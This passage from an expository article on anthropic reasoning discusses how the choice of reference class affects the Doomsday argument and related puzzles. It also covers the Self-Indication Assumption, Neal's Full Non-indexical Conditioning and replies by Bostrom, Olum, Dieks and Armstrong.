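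The argument that we are not freak observers does best on this test, because it works with any non-arbitrary class at least as wide as ℜe. Bostrom grouped it with a well-known objection to the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann. In 1895 Boltzmann tried to explain why entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, increases with time. He proposed that the universe as a whole has high entropy, that chance fluctuations occasionally produce regions of low entropy, and that we live in one of these because life cannot exist anywhere else. The objection is that small fluctuations are vastly more common than large ones, so most observers would see a much smaller region of low entropy than the enormous one around us.

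This objection works as long as your reference class includes moments like yours at which people see a somewhat smaller region, although a narrower class would be enough. The smallest fluctuation that could produce a moment like yours would be no larger than a brain, so if Boltzmann were right, you would probably be a freak observer. ℜe is wide enough for you to conclude that you are not one.

Carter's argument about evolution depends on slightly more. He wanted to estimate how many improbable steps intelligent life needed to evolve on Earth. Bostrom explains the method with a story about suitors who each have one hour to pick a series of locks by trial and error. A suitor who succeeds after 59 minutes probably had many difficult locks to pick, and one who succeeds after 35 minutes probably had few. Intelligent life on Earth took about 4 billion years to evolve, and the Sun will burn steadily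 for roughly 10 billion years in total, so Carter concluded that there were probably not many more than two improbable steps.

Carter's argument works only if planets where evolution was slow are about as likely to produce members of your reference class as planets where it was fast. Bostrom describes a class that fails this condition because it contains only moments at which someone is thinking that their planet is about 4.5 billion years old. Every member of this class finds the same age, so the age is no evidence about the number of steps. Bostrom sees no good reason to use such a class. But he allows that future research might show that civilisations that evolve late have quite different minds, which would weaken Carter's argument.

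The Doomsday argument does much worse, because it works only if your reference class includes people in the distant future, who may have different concerns and beliefs and perhaps even minds that run on different hardware. Bostrom concluded that nobody is obliged to use such a class. He thought the argument gives better grounds for doubting that huge numbers of future people will be in states very similar to ours, because that conclusion requires only a much narrower class.

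The ranking depends on which classes a reasonable person could use, and Bostrom admitted that we have little independent grasp of what "reasonable" means. If ℜU is the only reasonable class, the Doomsday argument works with every reasonable class and so passes the test. It fails only if narrower classes are also reasonable, and Bostrom's main reason for using narrower classes was to avoid results like those about Adam and Eve. Applying the test to Doomsday therefore adds little beyond asking whether one accepts those results.

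### Whether a class is like a prior

Neal rejected the comparison between choosing a reference class and choosing a prior. He argued that a prior reflects beliefs about the world, whereas the choice of class has no connection to factual beliefs and reflects an ethical judgement, if it reflects anything. He concluded that the choice should not influence what we believe about the facts.

Neal's main example is the Doomsday argument. Suppose humanity will total either 10<sup>11</sup> people, if it dies out soon, or 10<sup>14</sup>, if it colonises the galaxy, and the two are equally probable on ordinary evidence. If the reference class includes all humans, the odds of colonisation fall from 1 to 1/1000. Now suppose archaeologists discover that an extra 10<sup>11</sup> people lived in ancient China. The smaller total becomes about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> while the larger hardly changes, so the odds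 of colonisation double to 1/500. Neal asks whether Chinese archaeology should really affect our beliefs about colonising the galaxy.

The odds would also double without any discovery if we simply decided to count 10<sup>11</sup> earlier hominins as members of the class. Bostrom could reply that a discovery about the number of past humans is at least a discovery about the world, but that reply doesn't cover a decision about whom to count. Neal gives a similar example in which apes belong to the class only if they are intelligent enough, so research into whether apes can learn language would affect our estimate of our prospects in space.

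The Doomsday argument may even raise the odds of colonisation if the reference class consists of intellectual communities instead of individuals. There were many separate communities in the past, modern communications have joined them into one, and there would be many again if civilisation collapsed. A civilisation able to colonise the galaxy would probably stay in contact as a single community. Fewer communities would then exist if we colonise the galaxy than if we don't, and Doomsday reasoning favours the outcome with fewer members of the class.

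Bostrom could accept all these examples, because the Doomsday argument is already weak by his test of robustness. Neal's more general objection is harder to answer. In the Observation Equation, the reference class determines the probability that you are any particular observer-moment, given what the world contains. The class therefore does express a credence, but one may doubt whether any fact makes that credence right or wrong.

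Friederich (2017), in *Resolving the observer reference class problem in cosmology*, supports this doubt, although he accepts reference classes. The physicists Mark Srednicki and James Hartle had proposed testing reference classes empirically, by pairing each physical theory with a probability distribution over who we might be and using observations to compare the pairs. Friederich replies that repeated tosses can reveal a coin's real bias, but that there is no true distribution over who you might be, except the trivial one that gives probability 1 to the person you are.

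He illustrates the problem with Dungeon. Suppose a prisoner spreads her credence evenly over all hundred cells and then learns that her cell is blue. On Srednicki and Hartle's method, she counts this as a successful prediction and keeps the distribution, which still gives some probability to her being in a red cell. She should instead remove the red cells from it. If he is right, the comparison with priors fails in one important respect, because two people who disagree about a coin's bias can toss it until they agree, but no such experiment would show them which of their reference classes is correct.

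### Whether tailored classes work

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith regards reference classes as an invention. Since nobody thinks a random draw really took place, he asks what could make one class the correct one. He imagines a class made up of himself, Winston Churchill and the pigs that acted in the film *Babe*. This class is obviously arbitrary, but he sees no principled reason to choose humans over primates, or over all beings of roughly human intelligence. Even the universal class has an awkward boundary, because if a class can include observers you know you are not, it is unclear why it should exclude rocks and galaxies. Carlsmith grants that the comparison with priors helps, but he thinks needing a second mysterious quantity of this kind is a mark against a theory. He thinks people who use SSA should choose ℜU because it is the least arbitrary class.

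Bostrom also argues that tailoring the reference class to avoid unwelcome results does not work. In his example, God tosses a fair coin and creates people with red or blue jackets, and you see that yours is red.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal numbers | 1 red | 1 red, 1,000,000 blue |
| Equal numbers | 1,000,000 red | 1 red, 999,999 blue |

The version with unequal numbers resembles Incubator and the story of Adam and Eve, and Bostrom wants to allow you a credence of 1/2 in heads. The version with equal numbers resembles the freak-observer problem, and you should be almost certain of heads, because everyone has your evidence if the coin lands heads and almost nobody has it if it lands tails. But your credence is 1/2 in both versions if your class contains only people who know that their jackets are red, and you are almost certain of heads in both if it contains everyone.

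No intermediate reference class solves the problem. If the coin lands heads, everyone has a red jacket in both versions, and if it lands tails, the two populations differ by only one person. So any rule that treats blue jackets the same way in both versions will give practically the same answer.

*Observation Selection Theory* suggests a possible defence. In Incubator, the man who sees a white beard knows how the coin fell, but in Blackbeards and Whitebeards, people with white beards still don't know which theory is true. Bostrom could say that people belong in the same reference class only if they are all still unsure of the answer. This would explain why he puts people with different beards in separate classes in Incubator but in the same class in Blackbeards and Whitebeards. It would also work in cosmology, where both theories imply that some people measure 2.7 and others measure 3.1.

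It does not work in Carlsmith's version with equal numbers, because anyone with a blue jacket knows that the coin landed tails. The rule also makes your credence depend too much on small details. Suppose that one of the million people created on heads has a blue jacket instead of a red one. A blue jacket no longer proves tails, so everyone belongs to the same class. Your credence in heads after seeing your red jacket then rises from 1/2 to 99.9999%.

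### Whether the members must be observers

Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, asks why the reference class should consist of observers. He replaces the people in Leslie's Emeralds with green balls, three in one group and five thousand in another. If you hold one of the balls and don't know which group it came from, it seems reasonable to give a probability of 5000/5003 that it came from the larger one, as the people in Emeralds do for themselves. Burock concludes that SSA is one case of a general rule for cases where we don't know how something was selected, and that observers have no special role in that rule.

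Bostrom had considered a similar comparison with balls in an urn. He thought the cases differed because a physical process selects a ball, whereas no process selects which observer you are. In any case, a calculation is not shown to be wrong for observers just because it also works for balls.

Burock also denies that observer-moments can form a set suitable for calculating probabilities. He argues that nobody can identify another person's private experiences, and that experiences nobody can tell apart should count as a single outcome. But if a bag contains one red marble and 999 white ones that nobody can tell apart, the chance of drawing a white marble is 99.9%. He also assumes that the members of a class must be indistinguishable, which is true only of ℜ0, the class that Bostrom rejected.

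Burock's question about ants is more difficult. Physical theories cannot predict the number of observers unless we describe observers in physical terms. Burock argues that once we do, we could just as well test theories by the number of ants they predict, and ants are easier to define. Bostrom excludes rocks because they cannot bet or hold beliefs, which may exclude ants too. That explains why ants cannot use SSA, but it is less clear why the class should include only beings that can. Brewer and colleagues do not think members must be able to use the rule. They hold that one can treat a particular rock as a random member of the class of rocks and draw conclusions about rocks in general, whether or not rocks are conscious.

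### Attempts to find an objective class

Bostrom briefly considered narrowing the choice by adopting the rule that you expect to give correct answers to the largest fraction of the observer-moments that apply it. People with black beards and people with white beards could be applying the same rule, while Eve's descendants, who already know whether she had a child, would not need a rule. But it is hard to say when two moments are applying the same rule. You also need credences to calculate the expected fraction, and those depend on which rule you have adopted. He thought the method might at best eliminate rules that do worse than a rival by their own standards.

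The physicists Jaume Garriga and Alexander Vilenkin proposed limiting the reference class to observers who have exactly the same information as you. Friederich considers this too narrow, since the prisoners in Dungeon can reason as random members of the whole group even if they have different memories. He suggests including exactly the observers you could be, given your background information.

Friederich applies this rule to a theory on which intelligent Jovians live in Jupiter's atmosphere and greatly outnumber humans. Say there are 999 of them for every human. If the reference class includes both species, being human is a thousand times less probable on this theory than on one without Jovians, so you could almost rule out Jovians without looking for them. But your background information includes the fact that you are human, so Friederich's rule excludes Jovians from your class, and being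 human is no evidence against them. You could try to set aside your knowledge that you are human, but he doubts that you could then say what else you knew. For example, it is unclear whether you could still count the results of particle accelerators that humans built as known.

The rule determines a class only after you have decided what counts as background information. If you include everything you know, you cannot test a theory against a measurement you have already made, because you could not be anyone who got a different result. Friederich says that you must therefore set the measurement aside, but that there is "probably no single best recipe" for deciding what to keep. He asks only that you be able to count the observers you could be and justify the theories' prior probabilities. In Incubator, the rule does not determine whether a man should set aside the colour of his beard. If he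 does, his class contains both men and he ends with a credence of 1/3 in heads. If he keeps it as background, his credence is 1/2.

Brewer and colleagues instead use the question being asked to determine the smallest permissible class. If Alice was born in Wales and wants to estimate what share of the United Kingdom's population is Welsh, her class must include at least the whole United Kingdom. They hold that enlarging the class does not change her conclusions. Suppose she starts with no idea how the populations of Wales and the United States compare. Her Welsh birth raises the probability that Wales has more people from 1/2 to 3/4, and adding the rest of the United Kingdom and North America to the class only gives her more proportions to estimate.

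This gives the class a lower limit that does not depend on personal judgement. But someone who asks how many humans and posthumans there will ever be must include posthumans in the class, which brings back the Doomsday shift that Bostrom hoped to avoid with a narrower class. Above the lower limit, the choice of class can still matter, as the 10<sup>18</sup> aliens example showed.

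## Whether the Self-Indication Assumption removes the need to choose

The size of the reference class cancels out if one accepts both SSA and SIA. Neal showed that every wide enough class then gives the same result.

### How the class drops out

Suppose that if a hypothesis h is true, your reference class has C members and D of them have exactly your evidence. Under SSA, the probability of your evidence is D/C. Under SIA, you multiply the prior probability of h by C before considering that evidence. The weight of h is then

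P(h) × C × (D/C) = P(h) × D.

Your credence in h is this weight divided by the total weight of all the hypotheses. C no longer appears in the calculation, and you only have to count the observers who have your evidence.

Take Incubator again, with a second man in Room 2 if the coin lands heads. SIA raises the probability of heads from 1/2 to 2/3, because heads produces two observers and tails produces one. When you learn that you are in Room 1,

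P(Heads | Room 1) = (2/3 × 1/2) / (2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1) = 1/2.

If Room 2 would hold a rock, there is one observer either way, so SIA changes nothing and the answer is again 1/2. Someone who counted the rock as a member of the reference class would also get 1/2, as would someone unsure whether to count a chimpanzee.

Armstrong (2021), in *Anthropics*, describes a case in which the answer from SSA alone depends on how many outside observers exist. A machine creates one person in a tunnel if a fair coin lands heads and 99 if it lands tails, and N other observers exist elsewhere. You wake in the tunnel. If the reference class includes everyone, SSA gives heads a probability of (N + 99)/(100N + 198), which is 1/2 when N is 0, about 2% when N is 100, and close to 1% when N is very large. With SIA, the probability is 1% whatever N is.

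The cancellation requires only that the class contain everyone who could have your evidence. In Incubator, the men have the same evidence while they are in the dark, and SIA gives heads a probability of 2/3. A class of only black-bearded men would have one member on either outcome, so it would give 1/2. But few people would want such a class. Bostrom argues in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument* that if you cannot tell whether you are a certain observer, you should include that observer in the class, since otherwise you give zero credence to a possibility you have no grounds to rule out.

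Even the minimal class, ℜ0, meets this condition, and SIA fixes the problem that led Bostrom to reject that class. In Blackbeards and Whitebeards, twice as many people have your evidence if T1 is true as if T2 is true. SIA therefore doubles the weight of T1 relative to T2, which gives you the credence of 2/3 in T1 that Bostrom wanted.

The Doomsday shift disappears in the same way. SIA multiplies the weights of the two hypotheses by 200 billion and 200 trillion, and SSA divides them by the same numbers, so the probability of the smaller total stays at 5%. Excluding posthumans from the reference class does not change this result. The philosopher of physics Dennis Dieks published an early form of this objection in 1992, and Kopf, Krtous and Page showed in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?* (1994) that the cancellation is exact.

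### Whether your existence is evidence

SIA needs support other than its convenience, and the physicist Ken Olum tried to provide it. In *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (2000), he imagines that God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. Before you look at your number, SSA alone gives tails a probability of 50%, and SIA gives it about 99%.

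Olum compares this with two experiments that draw on a large pool of volunteers. In the first, the experimenter tosses a coin and picks ten people at random if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. If she picks you, you should be about 99% sure of tails, because you were a hundred times as likely to be picked on tails as on heads. In the second, she has promised to include you however the coin lands, so your inclusion is no evidence about the toss and your probability for tails should stay at 1/2. Olum argues that God's coin toss is like the first experiment, because everyone God creates can reason in the same way. In the second experiment, at most nine other people can have had the same guarantee as you, since there are only ten places if the coin lands heads. If there are a thousand subjects, the rest must have started with different information.

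Bostrom rejects the comparison because he thinks you are a sample only from the people who actually exist. He imagines a messenger who picks a possible observer at random and reports whether that observer exists. SIA would suit someone who hears the report, since the messenger could have reported that the observer did not exist. But you could never have discovered that you did not exist. Olum answers that a volunteer in a numbered room is also bound to find that she was picked, yet being picked is still evidence for her. However, she was in the pool before the toss and might not have been picked, and it is unclear whether anyone is in a similar pool before coming to exist.

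Two of Olum's other arguments do not depend on this comparison. In the first, a coin toss creates ten billion people if it lands tails and N if it lands heads. Under SIA, your credence in heads falls smoothly to zero as N shrinks to zero. Under SSA alone, it stays at 1/2 even when N is 1, then drops to zero when N is 0. The second argument uses a quantum coin. On the many-worlds interpretation, both outcomes occur and both groups exist, so even people who reject SIA agree that you are probably in the larger group. On an interpretation with a single outcome, they put the chance at 1/2. Olum thought it strange that an estimate of the danger to humanity should depend on how one interprets quantum mechanics.

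### The Presumptuous Philosopher

In Bostrom's best-known objection to SIA, physicists in the year 2100 are preparing an experiment to decide between two otherwise equally plausible theories. In Neal's version of the figures, one theory predicts about ten trillion intelligent species and the other about ten. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells the physicists that the experiment is unnecessary, because the first theory is a trillion times as likely to be true. If they run it anyway and the result favours the second theory, the philosopher will still favour the first, because even if such experiments mislead only once in a billion times, the odds on the first theory are still a thousand to one.

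The Doomsday shift cannot cancel this preference, because the philosopher does not know his birth rank among all observers in the universe. If he knew that he was, say, the 24,601st observer ever born, exactly one person would have that rank on either theory, and as Armstrong notes, SIA would leave the odds even. Bradley Monton tried to construct a Doomsday argument that works without knowledge of birth rank, which might have cancelled the preference. Bradley (2005), in *No doomsday argument without knowledge of birth rank*, argues that Monton failed.

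Bostrom adds a version of Incubator in which heads has a prior probability of one in a thousand but would produce a million observers. Before you know anything about your beard, SIA makes you about 99.9% sure of heads. It would also make you certain that the universe is infinite if you gave that any chance of being true, though whether the universe is infinite seems to be an open question in physics. Bostrom concludes that we should reject SIA.

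Olum accepts the philosopher's conclusion if the theories are equally probable before one counts observers. If everyone agreed on a single theory in which many universes exist, some of them a trillion times as large as others, he argues, nobody would object to the claim that we are probably in a large one. But he also suggests that a theory's prior probability might fall in proportion to the size of the universe it describes. Similarly, if a stranger promises you $10 tomorrow for a dollar today, you may refuse because you doubt he will pay. If you still refuse when he promises $10 million, your credence that he will pay must fall as the promise grows. With a penalty of this kind, the physicists' theories would be equally probable after one counts observers.

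The penalty must not depend on the number of members in the reference class. Dividing each prior by that number, C, would undo SIA and leave P(h) × D/C, which is SSA alone. The choice of class would then matter again, and the Doomsday shift would return. Olum's penalty avoids this because it depends on the size of the universe, but it does not help when two theories describe universes of the same size and one has far more observers.

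### Density and size

Neal thinks SIA is most defensible for theories of this last kind. His example is a 1983 theory by the astrophysicist Leonid Marochnik, in which planets like Earth form only in a narrow region of the galaxy where stars keep pace with the spiral arms. Suppose the region contains 1% of the stars. The rival theory allows such planets everywhere, and the two are equally plausible on ordinary evidence.

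Under SIA, the odds on Marochnik's theory start at 1 to 100, because it predicts a hundredth as many observers. If astronomers then find that the Sun lies in the special region, as Marochnik predicted, the odds rise to even. Under SSA alone, with all intelligent observers in the class, the odds start even and rise to 100 to 1. Leslie thought the correct prediction should count strongly in Marochnik's favour, and took the merely even odds under SIA as a reason to reject SIA. Olum replied that the prediction raises the theory's probability a hundredfold, but from a low starting point.

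Neal tests the two answers by supposing that, on both theories, a dozen intelligent beings made of plasma live in every star, including the Sun. When these beings learn that humans live on Earth, they count this against Marochnik's theory, because under that theory the Sun had only a 1% chance of being in the right region. When they learn that the Sun is in that region, they return to even odds, as we do under SIA. Neal compares this to finding a certain fish in an acidic lake. We can't tell from the discovery whether the fish lives only in acidic lakes, because the fish would be in this lake either way.

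If humans and star-beings share a reference class, SSA alone also makes them agree, at 100 to 1 for Marochnik. But the star-beings reach that answer only because they start out favouring his theory, since it implies fewer planet-dwellers and so made them more likely to be star-beings. This is Doomsday reasoning again, and its result depends on how many star-beings there are. If trillions live in every star, SSA gives everyone even odds. The number of star-beings seems irrelevant to where planets form, so the example supports SIA, at least for readers who already distrust Doomsday reasoning.

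Companions do not help when theories differ in the size of the universe. If one theory predicts 10<sup>24</sup> galaxies and another 10<sup>12</sup>, star-beings who reason as we do will share our trillion-to-one preference for the first and find it just as hard to accept. In a 2003 reply to Olum, Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković gave one version of the Presumptuous Philosopher that varied density and another that varied size. They expected SIA to fail in both. Neal accepts SIA's answer for density. He reaches no verdict on size because he doubts that we have any basis for prior probabilities about such things as the shape of space. Supporters of the smaller universe could also cancel this preference by adding a trillion similar universes to their theory. Olum seems to have come to doubt SIA within a few years.

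### Conditioning on all one's memories

Neal did not adopt SIA, although he liked most of its results. He thought that if the reference class cancels out, we should be able to reason without it. In his own method, Full Non-indexical Conditioning (FNC), you first assign each theory a prior probability on ordinary scientific grounds. You then take everything you remember, down to trivial details, and calculate how probable each theory makes it that someone with exactly those memories exists. Finally, you update by Bayes' theorem, without ever using the fact that this someone is you.

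Suppose a theory predicts n observers who might have had your memories, each with a tiny probability ε of having them. The probability that at least one does is

1 − (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup> ≈ nε, if nε is much less than 1.

The theory's weight is therefore its prior times nε. SSA and SIA together give the same weight, because SIA multiplies the prior by n and SSA multiplies it by ε.

The trivial details affect the probabilities. In one of Neal's examples, you are a subject in an experiment that has between 1 and 20 subjects, with each number equally probable. You toss a coin three times and get heads, tails, tails. If you update only on the fact that some subject got this sequence, the probability of 20 subjects is 6.9%. If you also include your hair colour, your school and your opinion of rice pudding, the probability of each number of subjects is proportional to that number, so the probability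 of 20 is 20/210, or 9.5%. You should expect this, since you were more likely to be recruited if there were many places.

FNC also avoids some adjustments that cancel out. Earth has about 10<sup>21</sup> times as many bacteria as humans. If the reference class includes all intelligent beings, SIA hugely raises the probability that bacteria are intelligent, and SSA then lowers it again because you are not a bacterium. FNC leaves the probability unchanged, because intelligent bacteria would not make it more likely that someone with your memories exists.

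FNC also does not always favour more crowded universes. Your memories include no contact with aliens. Let p be the probability that someone with your memories arises if no other species interferes. The conditions that raise p also make other species more common, so let kp be the expected number that would have interfered. On Neal's simple model, the probability that someone like you exists is p × e<sup>−kp</sup>, which is highest when kp is 1. Above that, a greater density of intelligent life counts against a theory.

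FNC stops agreeing with SIA when a universe is large enough to contain duplicates of you. Neal estimates that there are at least 10<sup>30,000,000,000</sup> possible sets of human memories, while the observable universe could have held at most about 10<sup>42</sup> observers. If the whole universe is large enough for observers to outnumber the possible sets of memories, somebody almost certainly has your memories whichever theory is true. FNC then can't distinguish between the theories, and the freak-observer problem returns. Armstrong explains that FNC is equivalent to SSA with ℜ0, the class of observers whose experiences are the same as yours, so FNC still uses a reference class, the narrowest one.

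This equivalence underlies an objection Armstrong made in an earlier blog post, also called *Anthropics*. Suppose the universe contains either one copy of you or 99, with equal probability, and all copies have identical memories. FNC gives each possibility a probability of 1/2, because someone with your memories exists either way. Each copy will now watch a long series of random coin tosses. Any given sequence is about 99 times as likely to be seen by some copy if there are 99, so your credence in 99 copies will rise to about 99% whatever you see. You know this in advance, yet FNC keeps your credence at 1/2 until the tosses begin. If the copies later forget every toss except the last, your credence falls to about 2/3.

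Neal has a partial defence, because the inconsistency arises only with perfect duplicates, and real observers are never exactly alike. Even Sleeping Beauty might see a fly crawl up the wall on Monday and down it on Tuesday, which is enough for FNC to give her a credence of 1/3 in heads as soon as she wakes. Neal also warned against drawing conclusions from assumptions as extreme as perfect duplication. But SIA gives 99% both before and after the tosses, so FNC is less stable than SIA in the cases where they differ.

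### Dieks on ordinary probabilities

Dieks later rejected the Doomsday argument without relying on SIA. In *Reasoning About the Future* (2005; published in *Synthese* in 2007), Dieks argues that our ordinary probabilities already take account of our place in history, because we use them for prediction knowing that we live now, a certain time before the events we are predicting. If so, the 5% probability of the smaller human total already reflects knowing roughly when one lives. The Doomsday argument treats it as the credence of someone who lacks that knowledge, and so updates on the date a second time.

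The calculation should therefore start from what you believe when you know the date and work backwards. If learning your birth rank multiplies the odds on the smaller total by a thousand, forgetting it should divide them by a thousand. The odds would fall from 5:95 to 5:95,000, a probability of about 0.005%, and learning your rank again would return the probability to 5%. These figures match those from SIA, but this calculation doesn't use your existence as evidence.

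On this view, the reference class can matter to someone who has forgotten the date, because it determines which people she thinks she might be, but it should not matter to us. The example of people who know about Crick and Watson is then no longer convincing, since 25% is already our final credence in extinction before 2100 and using either class should leave it unchanged. Bostrom held that a prior adjusted to suit a class no longer represents anyone's beliefs. Dieks can answer that such a prior represents what we would believe if we forgot the date.

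In *The Probability of Doom*, Dieks (2001) called the Doomsday argument "formally valid, but ineffective", because it relates a prior probability to a later one without fixing the value of either. Bostrom holds that the argument, if sound, shows that ordinary assessments of the threats to humanity underestimate the danger. They disagree about whether people who make such assessments have already used their knowledge of the date. It is hard to see how people could avoid this, since they are assessing the threats of their own time. Bostrom also could not find a case in which someone has all our evidence but not our birth rank, and this too counts in Dieks's favour.

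Dieks treats Sleeping Beauty in the same way. He says her credence in heads should be 1/3 when she does not know the day and 1/2 when she knows that it is Monday. He argues that people who answer 1/3 should reject the Doomsday argument and that people who answer 1/2, who he thinks are wrong, should accept it. His claim about the second group fits Lewis's view, on which Beauty's credence in heads rises to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday, just as the Doomsday argument favours the future with fewer people. Bostrom's hybrid model is an exception, because on it her credence is 1/2 both before and after she learns this.

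In *Doomsday and objective chance*, Thomas agrees with Dieks that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3 and that there is no special reason to expect doom. He derives both conclusions from a version of the Principal Principle, the rule that your credences should follow the objective chances you know about. The rule also yields chance-based versions of the sampling and indication assumptions, and he combines these into a single principle called Proportionality.

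### Decisions and infinite worlds

Armstrong would set credences aside and ask which action is best, given your values and what you know about the observers and how they decide. In his tunnel, suppose everyone must guess how the coin fell and all will guess alike. If you want as many people as possible to be right, you should guess tails, as SIA suggests, because 99 people will be right if the coin landed tails and only one if it landed heads. If you care only whether the people in your world are right, heads and tails are equally good guesses, as they are under SSA with only the people in the tunnel in the class. This approach needs no reference class to calculate a probability, but you must still decide whose success matters to you. Neal objected to using ethical judgement to choose a class, but it is appropriate here because it determines what you do, not what you believe about the coin.

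None of these methods works easily in an infinite universe. If C and D are both infinite, neither D/C nor its product with C has a definite value, so C can't be cancelled. SIA favors any infinite universe over any finite one but cannot compare two infinite ones by counting. FNC treats two infinite universes alike if each is certain to contain someone with your memories. This is a practical problem, because many theories of cosmic inflation, a period of very rapid early expansion, imply that space is infinite. Neal advised ignoring infinity for the time being, as everyone does in everyday life. He suspected that it would either disappear from a better theory or make little difference to questions about our own region of space.
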